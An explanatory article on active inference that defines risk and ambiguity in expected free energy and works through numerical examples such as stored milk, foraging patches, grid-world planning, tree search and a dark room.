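# Risk and Ambiguity in Active Inference: How an Agent Scores Its Plans

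## What are risk and ambiguity, and what kind of agent has them?

Active inference is a theory of how living creatures perceive, learn and act. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it from the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how organisms stay within the conditions they can survive in. Engineers now also use it to build artificial agents. According to the theory, a creature carries a probabilistic model of how its sensations come about. It perceives by adjusting its picture of the world to fit its sensations, and it acts by changing the world to bring about the sensations it prefers. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists reading, eye movements, visual neglect, impulsive choice and the video game Doom among the things researchers have modelled with it.

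An active inference agent scores each possible plan by its expected free energy, which is the sum of risk and ambiguity, and favours plans with low scores. Risk measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts under a plan are from the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the true state of the world. In economics, by contrast, risk means uncertainty with known odds and ambiguity means uncertainty with unknown odds.

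### An agent that cannot see the state of the world

A hidden state is a fact about the world that the agent cannot see directly and must infer from its observations. In an example from Da Costa and colleagues, a person near a heat source observes warmth, and the temperature of the source is the hidden state. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent receives an observation that depends on that state, and the agent acts. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, a rule called the Markov property. Engineers call this setting a partially observable Markov decision process.

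The owner of an opened carton of milk wants it to smell fine tomorrow morning, and can leave it overnight in the fridge or on the counter. The hidden state is whether the milk is fresh or sour, and the observation is whether it smells fine or off. Two states are a crude description of a carton whose bacterial count could take millions of values, but an agent's model usually has far fewer states than its environment, as van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) note in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*.

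What the owner knows about milk takes the form of a generative model: probabilities for how actions change hidden states and how hidden states produce observations. The observation probabilities, P(o|s), give the chance of each observation o in each hidden state s. Cold milk has little smell, so suppose that sour milk still smells fine four times in ten. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Hidden state | Smells fine | Smells off | Entropy of the row, in nats |
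|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Sour | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

The transition probabilities, P(s′|s, a), give the chance that state s turns into state s′ after action a. In this example, fresh milk stays fresh overnight with probability 0.9 in the fridge and 0.3 on the counter, and sour milk stays sour in either place. The model also needs probabilities for the starting state. Here the owner has just opened the carton and is sure that the milk is fresh.

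The owner can use these numbers to predict the morning's state and smell. The letter q stands for the agent's beliefs, and in this literature a belief is a probability distribution, whether or not anyone consciously holds it. Under the fridge plan, the predicted states, q(s|plan), are 0.9 fresh and 0.1 sour. To get the predicted observations, q(o|plan), the owner multiplies each row of the table by the probability of its state and adds the rows. The chance of a fine smell is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85 under the fridge plan and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55 under the counter plan.

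### Goals as probabilities

The description so far leaves out what the owner wants. Active inference represents this with a preference distribution, C(o), rather than the numerical reward that reinforcement learning would give each outcome. The distribution gives high probability to the outcomes the agent wants. In this example, the owner's distribution gives probability 0.95 to a fine smell and 0.05 to an off one.

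Rewards and preference distributions can be converted into each other. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) describes the preference distribution as proportional to an exponentiated reward, so that C(o) ∝ exp(R(o)). By this formula, the owner values a fine smell over an off one by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94 units of reward. A distribution of 0.6 and 0.4 would rank the outcomes in the same order, but with a gap of only 0.41. A larger gap means sharper preferences, and this sharpness determines how much risk weighs against everything else in a plan's score.

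Preferences and predictions are both probability distributions over the same outcomes. For example, the owner predicts a fine smell with probability 0.85 and prefers it with probability 0.95. Earlier papers often wrote P(o) for both. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, call that notation "unfortunate" and insist that preferences are not part of the generative model. Van Oostrum and colleagues also keep the two separate. But Parr, Friston and Pezzulo (2023), in *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference*, treat an agent's drives as prior beliefs inside its model. This is closer to the theory's original idea that a creature acts to make its expectations about itself come true. Using the separate symbol C for preferences is safer in calculations, because risk is a comparison of C with the prediction.

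### Entropy and divergence

Both terms of the cost come from information theory. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −ln p: zero for a certainty, and larger the less likely the outcome. Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution,

H[p] = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. For fresh milk this is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33. For sour milk, whose smell is harder to predict, it is 0.67. With two outcomes entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, the value for a fair coin, so the smell of cold sour milk is close to a coin toss. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. In a grid world that Heins builds in *Tutorial 1*, an introduction to the active inference software pymdp, one square is "blurry": an agent standing there sees itself in any of three squares with probability 1/3 each. That square has an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10 nats.

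The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another over the same outcomes:

KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q ln(q/p).

Risk is zero when the predicted and preferred distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the fridge, comparing the prediction with the owner's preferences gives a risk of 0.85 ln(0.85/0.95) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.05) = 0.07 nats. For the counter, it is 0.55 ln(0.55/0.95) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.05) = 0.69 nats.

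Unlike a true distance, the divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Putting the preferences first and the counter prediction second gives 0.41 instead of 0.69. Active inference puts the prediction first, so each outcome is weighted by its predicted probability, and the outcomes that add most to the divergence are those that a plan makes likely and the agent hardly wants. If C gives zero probability to an outcome the plan could produce, the divergence is infinite. A goal that gives zero probability to every other outcome therefore rules out any plan that has a chance of missing it.

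### Free energy for beliefs and free energy for plans

The theory has two quantities with similar names. Variational free energy scores the agent's present beliefs in the light of an observation that has already come in. It equals complexity minus accuracy:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ P(s)] − Σₛ q(s) ln P(o|s).

Complexity, the divergence, is how far the new beliefs q(s) have moved from the earlier ones P(s). Accuracy is how well the new beliefs account for the observation. Suppose the carton spent the night in the fridge and smells off in the morning. If the owner sticks to the prediction of 0.9 fresh, complexity is zero but accuracy is poor, at −2.12, so F is 2.12. Bayes' rule would move the belief to 0.6 fresh and 0.4 sour. That raises complexity to 0.31 but improves accuracy to −1.59, so F falls to 1.90. No belief can bring F lower, because variational free energy can never fall below surprise, and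 the surprise of the off smell is −ln 0.15, or 1.90. In large models the exact answer takes too much computation, so the agent looks for the lowest F within a simpler family of distributions.

A plan's observations have not arrived yet, so it needs a different score, the expected free energy, G. Parr and colleagues match the terms of G to those of variational free energy: risk is the counterpart of complexity, and ambiguity is, "loosely speaking", the inaccuracy that the agent expects. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) explains the name similarly, calling the sum of risk and ambiguity a free energy because it adds a relative entropy (another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence) to an expected energy. Researchers have not settled whether this likeness justifies adding the two terms.

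### The two terms

Risk is the divergence of the observations that the agent predicts under a plan from the observations that it prefers. Ambiguity is the entropy of the observations given the hidden state, averaged over the states to which the agent expects the plan to lead. The cost of a plan is their sum:

G(plan) = KL[q(o|plan) ‖ C(o)] + Σₛ q(s|plan) H[P(o|s)].

Papers usually write the second sum as an expectation, E, over q(s|plan), which means the same thing.

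For the milk, the fridge plan has a risk of 0.07 and an ambiguity of 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 0.67 = 0.36, so G is 0.43 nats. The counter plan has a risk of 0.69 and an ambiguity of 0.57, so G is 1.26 nats. The fridge plan is better on both terms, but most of its G is ambiguity. A colder fridge could not eliminate that ambiguity, because the smell would still mislead the owner one time in ten even if the milk were certain to stay fresh.

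Ambiguity belongs to the link between states and observations, the rows of the table, and is separate from the agent's doubt about which state it is in. Suppose an owner finds the carton after three days on the counter, knows for certain that the milk is sour, and puts it in the fridge to cool. The owner has no doubt about the state, yet the ambiguity of sniffing the cold milk is 0.67, because cold sour milk smells fine nearly as often as not. Now suppose another owner has no idea whether the milk is fresh, but the carton has a strip that turns red whenever the milk is sour and never otherwise. This owner's doubt about the state is as great as it can be with two possibilities, but the ambiguity of looking at the strip is zero. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* describes ambiguity as a score for the precision of the mapping between hidden states and observations.

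The agent's beliefs enter the calculation as weights, with q(s|plan) setting how much each row counts. A plan can therefore lower ambiguity only by leading to states with more predictable observations. The standard example, which Da Costa and colleagues use, is switching on a light in a dark room. If observations had the same entropy in every state, ambiguity would be equal for all plans, and if the state fully determined the observation, ambiguity would be zero. In both cases, risk alone would rank the plans.

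### Variants in the literature

Many papers define risk over hidden states instead of observations. The preference distribution C(s) then describes which states the agent wants to bring about, and risk is KL[q(s|plan) ‖ C(s)]. The owner would prefer that the milk be fresh, however it smelled. The ambiguity term stays the same, but the two versions of risk can give the same plan different scores. Nuijten and colleagues define risk over states, as does *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), while van Oostrum and colleagues define it over observations. Champion and colleagues criticize the literature for having no single agreed definition of expected free energy from which the others follow.

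Some papers also subtract a third term, novelty, which is the information a plan is expected to give about the parameters of the generative model rather than its hidden states. An owner who was unsure whether sour milk smells fine four times in ten or only twice could find out by sniffing cartons already known to be sour, and novelty would lower that plan's G. In a model whose probabilities are all fixed, like the one above, novelty is zero and G is just risk plus ambiguity.

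When a plan covers several steps, the agent computes risk and ambiguity for each future time step and adds them up. This sum is a simplification, which Van Oostrum and colleagues obtain by treating beliefs about different steps as independent of one another, and preferences about different steps likewise.

Most active inference papers use "policy" to mean a fixed sequence of future actions, but in reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that picks an action according to the situation. Nuijten and colleagues avoid the clash by calling the fixed sequence a plan. A contingent plan is a rule that lets later actions depend on what the agent has observed by then. There is no difference between the two for a single decision tonight. If the owner could also get up at midnight, sniff the carton and move it, a plan would fix in advance whether to move it, while a contingent plan would let that depend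 on the smell.

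## How does an agent compute the two costs and choose an action?

At every time step, an active inference agent updates its beliefs about the present state, predicts where each plan would lead, adds up the risk and ambiguity along the way, and uses the totals to choose an action. It then receives a new observation and repeats the cycle. Heins writes this cycle as a short program, and van Oostrum and colleagues give the equations behind it.

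### One turn of the cycle

To infer the present state, the agent uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability predicted for each state by the probability of the observation in that state:

q(sₜ) ∝ P(oₜ|sₜ) × predicted probability of sₜ.

When the milk smells off after a night in the fridge, the products are 0.09 for fresh and 0.06 for sour. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.6 fresh and 0.4 sour, the owner's belief from the previous section.

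The owner then rolls this belief forward under each plan for the coming night, using the transition probabilities:

q(sₜ₊₁|plan) = Σ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, a) q(sₜ), summed over the present states sₜ.

Milk that is fresh now has a 0.9 chance of staying fresh in the fridge, so the chance of fresh milk tomorrow is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. On the counter it is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The owner predicts tomorrow's smell from these probabilities, compares the prediction with the preferences to get risk, and averages the entropies of the two rows of the observation table to get ambiguity.

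| | Fridge again | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the milk is fresh tomorrow | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Chance that it smells fine tomorrow | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Risk, in nats | 0.389 | 0.860 |
| Ambiguity, in nats | 0.485 | 0.610 |
| G, in nats | 0.874 | 1.470 |

Both plans have higher costs than they did the evening before, when the fridge's was 0.43 and the counter's was 1.26, because the owner now doubts that any fresh milk is left to protect.

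### From costs to a choice

Most versions of the theory turn these costs into probabilities instead of simply taking the cheapest plan. The rule is

P(plan) = exp(−γ G(plan)) / Σ exp(−γ G),

where the sum runs over all plans. Computer scientists know this function as the softmax. The number γ is the choice precision, and it sets how strongly the agent favours the plan with the lowest G.

The choice probabilities depend only on the differences between costs. The fridge's cost is 0.596 nats lower than the counter's, so at a choice precision of 1 the odds in its favour are exp(0.596), or about 1.8 to 1. The owner therefore uses the fridge with probability 0.64 and leaves the milk out with probability 0.36. At a choice precision of 5 the fridge's probability rises to 0.95, and at zero the two options are equally likely. Da Costa and colleagues point out that high precision makes the choice winner-take-all.

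In *Active Inference*, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017) treat choice precision as something the agent infers as it goes along. Each new observation can shift the probabilities of the plans, because plans differ in how well they fit what has happened so far. If the shift favours plans with low G, choice precision rises, and if it favours plans with high G, choice precision falls. The researchers relate these changes to bursts of dopamine, which neuroscientists often interpret as signals of a change in expected reward. They also assign the quantities in their model to particular brain areas, but warn readers not to take that assignment too seriously.

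According to *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues, 2021), engineers usually set choice precision to 1 or just take the plan with the smallest G.

### Two patches of food

The fridge beats the counter on both risk and ambiguity, so the owner of the milk never has to trade one against the other. A forager choosing between two patches does. Patch 1 either holds food or is empty, with even odds, and a visit shows which. At patch 2 food turns up by chance on 80% of visits. The hidden state is whether patch 1 holds food, and the observation is whether the forager finds any. The forager's model gives these chances of finding food:

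| | If patch 1 holds food | If patch 1 is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Visit patch 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Visit patch 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The preference distribution gives 0.8 to finding food and 0.2 to finding none.

At patch 1 the forager predicts food with probability 0.5, so the risk is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 nats.

The ambiguity is zero because a forager who knew whether patch 1 held food would also know what it would find there. G is therefore 0.223.

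At patch 2 the predicted outcomes are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as the preferred ones, so the risk is zero. But knowing the hidden state would not help the forager to predict what it finds, and the entropy of an 80–20 outcome is

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.500 nats.

That is the ambiguity of patch 2 and also its G.

At a choice precision of 1, the weights are exp(−0.223) = 0.800 for patch 1 and exp(−0.500) = 0.606 for patch 2. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 57% for patch 1 and 43% for patch 2. The forager favours patch 1 even though it would find food there only half the time.

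This result depends on where the modeller puts the uncertainty. Suppose the model had a second hidden state for whether patch 2 holds food today, with a 0.8 probability that it does, and a visit revealed the answer. The forager would find food at patch 2 as often as before. But patch 2's ambiguity would drop to zero and its risk would stay at zero, so the forager would favour it by 56% to 44%. Two models that predict the same amount of food can therefore rank the patches differently.

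### How sharp preferences flip the choice

Now let the forager want food more strongly, with a preference of 0.99 for food and 0.01 for none. The risk of patch 1 rises to

0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.96 = 1.61 nats,

almost all of it from the even chance of an outcome that the forager hardly tolerates. Patch 2 now has a risk of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01) = 0.43. Its ambiguity is still 0.50, since preferences play no part in that term, and its G is 0.93. The choice flips, and the forager goes to patch 2 with probability 66%.

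Somewhere between the two preferences the patches must cost the same. Write c for the preference for food. The two costs are

G₁ = 0.5 ln(0.5/c) + 0.5 ln(0.5/(1−c)) = −ln 2 − 0.5 ln c − 0.5 ln(1−c)

G₂ = 0.8 ln(0.8/c) + 0.2 ln(0.2/(1−c)) + 0.500 = −0.8 ln c − 0.2 ln(1−c).

The ambiguity of patch 2 disappears from the last expression because it cancels the terms 0.8 ln 0.8 and 0.2 ln 0.2 in the risk. Subtracting one cost from the other leaves

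G₁ − G₂ = 0.3 ln(c/(1−c)) − ln 2.

The patches cost the same when ln(c/(1−c)) = (ln 2)/0.3 = 2.31. The odds c/(1−c) are then 2^(10/3), or about 10.1 to 1, so c is about 0.91.

| Preference for food | G of patch 1 (risk + ambiguity) | G of patch 2 (risk + ambiguity) | Probability of patch 1 at choice precision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 + 0 = 0.22 | 0 + 0.50 = 0.50 | 57% |
| 0.91 | 0.56 + 0 = 0.56 | 0.06 + 0.50 = 0.56 | 50% |
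| 0.99 | 1.61 + 0 = 1.61 | 0.43 + 0.50 = 0.93 | 34% |

The formula for G₁ − G₂ compares the extra reward expected at patch 2 with the information gained at patch 1. The probability of food is 0.3 higher at patch 2. By the conversion between preferences and rewards in the previous section, finding food has a reward of ln(c/(1−c)) relative to finding none, so the forager expects an extra reward of 0.3 ln(c/(1−c)) at patch 2. Patch 1 has an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because visiting it settles a fifty-fifty question. At a preference of 0.8, food is worth 1.39 and the extra reward is only 0.42, less than the information gain. At 0.99, food is worth 4.60 and the extra reward is 1.38, more than the information gain.

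If food turned up at patch 2 on only 60% of visits, the advantage would shrink to 0.1, and the forager would have to prefer food by more than 1,000 to 1 before it went there. If food were certain at patch 2, a forager with a preference of 0.8 for food would be indifferent between the patches. Certain food has no ambiguity, but its risk is ln(1/0.8) = 0.223, which equals the total cost of patch 1. Risk measures how far a plan's expected outcomes are from the preferred distribution, so a plan that delivers food more reliably than the forager prefers also carries risk. An agent that maximised its chance of food would choose patch 2 in all of these cases.

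Choice precision multiplies both costs alike, so it doesn't move the crossing point. It only changes how reliably the forager picks the patch that has the lower total cost at a given preference sharpness. With a preference of 0.8 and a choice precision of 10, the forager picks patch 1 94% of the time instead of 57%. With a preference of 0.99 and the same choice precision, it almost never picks patch 1.

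The same trade-off between reward and information occurs in much larger systems. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, built an agent that learns to control simulated machines, such as a pendulum that it has to swing upright. They define its preferences as proportional to exp(reward/τ), where τ is a temperature. Dividing the reward by τ has the same effect on the ranking of plans as multiplying the information by τ, so a higher temperature, meaning flatter preferences, makes the agent explore more. The engineer therefore sets the weight on exploration by choosing the scale of the preferences, whereas in other systems the engineer sets it explicitly. The exact scale may not matter much, since on three control problems their agent succeeded in every run with scales between a tenth of the usual value and the usual value.

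### Planning several steps ahead

For a plan with several actions, the agent repeats the calculation at each future step, starting from the belief it predicted for the previous step, and adds up the results. The entropy of each row of the observation table is the same under every plan, so the agent has to compute it only once.

In the grid world that Heins built, an agent on a 3 × 3 board can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and its preferred square is the bottom right corner. The preference distribution gives that square probability 1 and the others 0, so the risk of every other square should be infinite. The software avoids infinities by replacing zero with about 10⁻¹⁶, which gives each of those squares a risk of 36.84 nats.

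When the agent started next to the goal, looking one move ahead was enough. From the opposite corner, every move led to a square that cost 36.84, so the agent had no reason to prefer any of them, and after four moves it was only one square from where it had started. Heins then let it score plans of three moves. The goal was four moves from the corner, so none of these plans could reach it, and the agent again began by moving at random. Once it happened to come within three moves of the goal, it went straight there and stayed. From three moves away, a plan that reached the goal on its third move cost 2 × 36.84 = 73.7, and a plan that missed it cost 110.5.

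The agent also has to choose one action using its probabilities over whole plans. In van Oostrum and colleagues' version, it draws a plan at random according to those probabilities, carries out the first action and discards the rest. It then draws a new plan after the next observation. In Heins's version, the agent adds up the probabilities of all plans that begin with the same action and draws an action from the totals. Each action has the same chance of being chosen under either method.

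Da Costa and colleagues also add up the plan probabilities for each action, but their agent always takes the action with the largest total, which may not be the one the most probable plan starts with. For example, if one plan that starts by going left has probability 0.40, and two plans that start by going right have probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the agent goes right because the total for right is 0.60.

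### The number of plans

Heins's agent has five actions, so it has 5 plans of one step, 5⁴ = 625 of four steps, almost 10 million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. Early active inference agents scored every plan on their list, so researchers kept the lists short. In the maze simulations of Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, for example, each plan has two actions.

One remedy is to abandon bad plans early. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that the agent stop scoring a plan once its cost is far above that of the best plan, and they cite research finding that people planning in their heads similarly stop when they come to a large loss. Stopping early makes sense because risk and ambiguity are never negative, so a plan's running total never falls, and a plan whose total already exceeds that of a finished plan cannot end up better. Da Costa and colleagues concede that this pruning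 cannot cope with very long plans, and they suggest that people may manage by planning on several levels at once, with slow, coarse plans setting the context for quick, detailed ones.

An agent can also score only a small sample of the possible plans. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that draws a limited number of plans at random, scores them, and keeps those with the lowest G. Actions in those plans then become more likely in the next round of draws. The agent can miss a good plan if it never draws a similar one.

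### Searching a tree

Plans that begin with the same actions share the same early predictions, so scoring each plan separately repeats work. Arranging the plans in a tree avoids this. The root is the agent's present belief, each branch is an action, and each node holds the belief the agent would have after the actions leading to it. A search program can then grow the tree mainly where the costs are low.

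The program that Maisto and colleagues wrote does this in four stages, which it repeats thousands of times:

1. It walks down the existing tree from the root, choosing branches at random but favouring those with low G and those that it has seldom tried.
2. When it reaches a node with an untried action, it adds a new node for that action.
3. It computes the risk and ambiguity of the new node and multiplies their sum by a discount that shrinks with depth.
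4. It passes the result back up the path, updating the estimated cost of every node on the way.

The agent then picks one action at the root, carries it out and searches again. In most programs of this type, called Monte Carlo tree search, the third stage plays out random sequences of actions to estimate a node's value. Maisto and colleagues skip these playouts because they think G already covers both the reward and the information a node offers.

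They tested the method on a problem designed to mislead tree searches. At each step the agent can take a reward and stop, or continue. The reward for stopping shrinks the longer the agent waits, but continuing to the end brings the largest reward. A standard search program took the early rewards even when the tree was only 10 steps deep. The active inference program reached the end, though it did worse as the trees grew to 100 and 1,000 steps.

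The harder test was RockSample, in which a rover uses an unreliable sensor to find the valuable rocks on a grid. On a 7 × 7 grid with eight rocks, the rover has 13 actions and the program looks about 19 steps ahead, which makes more than 10²¹ possible plans. The program averaged about 53,000 simulations and a score of about 18.5. POMCP, a well-known search program, scored 16.8, and three other planners scored 20.9 to 21.5. On an 11 × 11 grid with 11 rocks, the program scored about 15.8, while POMCP scored 18.6 and the best planner scored nearly 22.

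Maisto and colleagues object that the other planners maximise the score that the test reports, while theirs minimises G. The comparison still shows that tree search lets active inference handle problems far too large for listing every plan. It provides no evidence that G guides a search better than reward does. Their planner also relied on hand-written hints about which actions to try first, a common practice on this test. Without them, its scores fell to 13.4 and 6.2.

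Other researchers have built the tree into the agent's generative model, adding future states as the search reaches them, an approach they call branching time active inference. *Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, 2021) reports a test on finding a route through a network. The memory needed by the standard method grew exponentially with the size of the problem, while the branching version could handle larger networks.

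Exponential growth can come from the number of features in a model as well as from long plans. A model that describes an object by its shape, size, orientation and position has to cover every combination of these, and one set of test images has 760,320 combinations. Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2022), in *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference*, keep the features separate and compute G as one risk term for each group of observations plus one ambiguity term for each observation. Their agent solved the whole task in 2.6 seconds, while an earlier version had solved 96.9% of it in 5.1 seconds.

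### Letting later actions depend on observations

The plans so far fix their later actions in advance. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out that a G scoring fixed sequences leaves out how the agent would change course after different observations. Replanning at every step only partly makes up for this, because the agent still chooses its present action as if it would ignore what it learns.

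The forager example shows the difference. Suppose the forager's preference for food is 0.99, it will make three visits, and patch 1 either always holds food or never does. Among fixed plans, three visits to patch 2 have the lowest cost, at 3 × 0.93 = 2.79 nats. One visit to patch 1 and two to patch 2 cost 1.61 + 1.86 = 3.47 nats.

A contingent plan can do better. The forager starts at patch 1 and returns there if it finds food, or moves to patch 2 if it finds none. The first visit costs 1.61. If patch 1 holds food, the forager can be certain of food on both later visits, at a cost of only 0.01 each. If patch 1 is empty, the later visits cost 0.93 each. The average total is

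1.61 + 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1.86 = 2.55 nats,

which is less than 2.79. So a forager that always takes the cheapest option goes to patch 1 first if it considers contingent plans and to patch 2 if it considers only fixed ones. The second forager never visits patch 1, and so replanning never gives it the chance to find out what is there. If there were only two visits, the contingent plan would cost 2.08 against 1.86 for two visits to patch 2, and both foragers would stay away from patch 1.

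*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) builds this kind of foresight into G itself. The cost of an action becomes the risk and ambiguity of the next step plus the average cost of what the agent would do afterwards, given the beliefs it would hold after each possible observation. That later cost includes the cost of the step after it, and so on to the horizon. The average weights each later action by how likely the agent is to take it, so the forager's calculation above, which always uses the lowest-cost next action, corresponds to a very high choice precision.

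Champion, Da Costa and Grześ (2021), in *Branching Time Active Inference*, connect the two approaches to the direction in which the program passes costs through the tree. If it passes them forward, from the root towards the tips, each tip gets the total cost of one fixed plan, as in ordinary active inference. If it passes them backward, each first action collects the costs of what could follow it, as in sophisticated inference.

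Foresight makes the tree larger because it must branch on observations as well as actions. The forager has 2³ = 8 fixed plans for three visits, but 4³ = 64 paths of actions and observations. For an agent with 5 actions and 9 possible observations, four steps produce about 4.1 million paths instead of 625. Sophisticated inference limits this growth by following only the paths the agent considers probable enough.

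### Planning without a tree

Some researchers want to eliminate the search. According to the free energy principle, everything an organism does comes from minimising variational free energy. Nuijten and colleagues argue that, if so, the inference that produces beliefs should also produce plans, without a separate search program. Their method adds terms to the variational free energy so that minimising it also yields beliefs about actions that pick out a good plan.

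Nuijten and de Vries apply this approach to machines whose actions are continuous, such as how hard to push, so the possible plans cannot be listed even for a single step. Their agent starts with a provisional sequence of actions and calculates how the sequence's cost would change if each action were slightly different. It then adjusts all the actions at once in the direction that lowers the cost, repeats this many times, and plans afresh at every step. The amount of computation no longer multiplies with each extra step the agent plans ahead, but small adjustments can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. In their model, the noise in the observations is the same in every state, so ambiguity is equal for all plans. The agent explores because gaining information about its model's parameters also lowers the cost.

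## Does lowering ambiguity mean seeking information?

Lowering ambiguity is only partly a way of seeking information. Low ambiguity means that an observation would reliably reflect the hidden state. How much the agent learns from it also depends on how unsure the agent was beforehand. For example, someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing from a perfect thermometer. For the two food patches, the difference in score was a trade-off between extra reward and information gained. The same is true of any pair of plans, because risk plus ambiguity always equals the sum of two other terms, one for information and one for reward.

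### Rewriting the cost

Information gain is how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs about hidden states. It is the divergence of the beliefs after each possible observation from the beliefs before it, averaged over the observations that the agent predicts under the plan:

information gain = Σₒ q(o|plan) KL[q(s|o, plan) ‖ q(s|plan)].

Pragmatic value is the expected log probability of those observations under the preference distribution:

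pragmatic value = Σₒ q(o|plan) ln C(o).

Since C is proportional to an exponentiated reward, pragmatic value is the expected reward plus a constant that is the same for every plan.

The derivation starts from the definition of G:

G = Σₒ q(o|plan) ln [q(o|plan)/C(o)] + ambiguity.

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the risk splits into two sums:

G = Σₒ q(o|plan) ln q(o|plan) − Σₒ q(o|plan) ln C(o) + ambiguity.

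The first sum is the entropy of the predicted observations with its sign reversed, and the second is the pragmatic value. Putting the entropy and the ambiguity together gives

G = −(H[q(o|plan)] − ambiguity) − pragmatic value.

The remaining step is to show that the bracket equals the information gain. Both entropies are averages over pairs of a state and an observation, whose joint probability is q(o, s|plan) = q(s|plan) P(o|s). The bracket is therefore

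Σ q(o, s|plan) ln [P(o|s)/q(o|plan)].

By Bayes' rule, P(o|s)/q(o|plan) is the same ratio as q(s|o, plan)/q(s|plan). Substituting it turns the sum into the definition of information gain, and so

risk + ambiguity = −(information gain) − (pragmatic value).

Champion and colleagues prove the same identity starting from the right-hand side. Their use of Bayes' rule requires that the plan affect observations only through the hidden states, as in every model so far. The identity also requires risk over observations, the version in the examples here.

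The milk on its first night gives a check:

| In nats | Fridge | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Ambiguity | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Information gain | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Pragmatic value | −0.49 | −1.38 |
| G, from either pair | 0.43 | 1.26 |

The counter plan has both higher ambiguity and higher information gain. Milk left on the counter is more likely to turn sour, and the smell of sour milk is hard to predict, which raises the ambiguity. But the owner is also much less sure what a night on the counter will do to the milk, so they can learn more from a sniff in the morning.

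### The part of the information drive that sits in risk

The derivation shows that information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. A plan can therefore yield more expected information either because its observations are more reliable or because they are less predictable. The ambiguity term reflects only their reliability. Their unpredictability is counted in the risk term, which subtracts the entropy of the predicted observations.

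The two ways of inspecting a carton from the first section, sniffing cold milk and looking at a strip that turns red if the milk is sour, show the two parts at work:

| Owner's belief | Inspection | Entropy of predicted observations | Ambiguity | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly sour | Strip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainly sour | Sniff | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Fresh or sour, even odds | Strip | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
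| Fresh or sour, even odds | Sniff | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The strip has no ambiguity for either owner, but only the owner who is unsure learns anything from it. For that owner, it is also the better inspection by 0.54 nats, and nearly all of that advantage comes from its lower ambiguity.

Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between states and observations. It is symmetric, so one can compute it from the entropy of either variable (Kiefer, 2025, *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*). Information gain is therefore also the agent's present uncertainty about the state minus the uncertainty it expects to have after the observation, and it can never exceed the present uncertainty.

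An earlier version of the theory, in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013), scores a plan by risk alone, the divergence of its likely outcomes from the desired ones. They split this divergence, as above, into the entropy of the outcomes and their expected utility, and identify the entropy with exploration. If all outcomes are about equally good, the agent tries to visit all of them. They suggest that this is why people like variety more when they buy chocolate bars than when they buy cars. But entropy measures variety whether or not the agent learns anything from it. In the full G, ambiguity cancels the credit for variety that is only noise.

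### The dark room

Suppose a dark room contains one of two equally likely scenes, and switching on the light would show which. The agent can see black, scene 1 or scene 2, and its flat preferences give each a probability of 1/3.

The modeller has to decide what the agent sees in the dark. If it always sees black, the risk is ln(1/(1/3)) = ln 3 = 1.099 nats, and the ambiguity is zero because the observation is certain. If the modeller instead treats darkness as noise, the agent seems to see scene 1 or scene 2 at random, regardless of which is really there. The risk is then ln((1/2)/(1/3)) = 0.405 nats and the ambiguity is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. With the light on, the agent also predicts the two scenes with even odds, but the scene in the room determines which one it sees, so the risk is again 0.405 nats and the ambiguity is zero.

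| | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, always black | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 |
| Dark, random scenes | 0.405 | 0.693 | 1.099 |
| Light on | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 |

Darkness has the same G under both descriptions, and the light's G is 0.693 nats lower, which is the information the agent gains by finding out which scene is there. If the agent saw all three observations equally often in the dark, the risk would be zero and the ambiguity 1.099, for the same total. With flat preferences, the pragmatic value is −ln 3 for every plan, so G is always 1.099 minus the information gain. Darkness gives no information however the modeller describes it, so its G is always 1.099.

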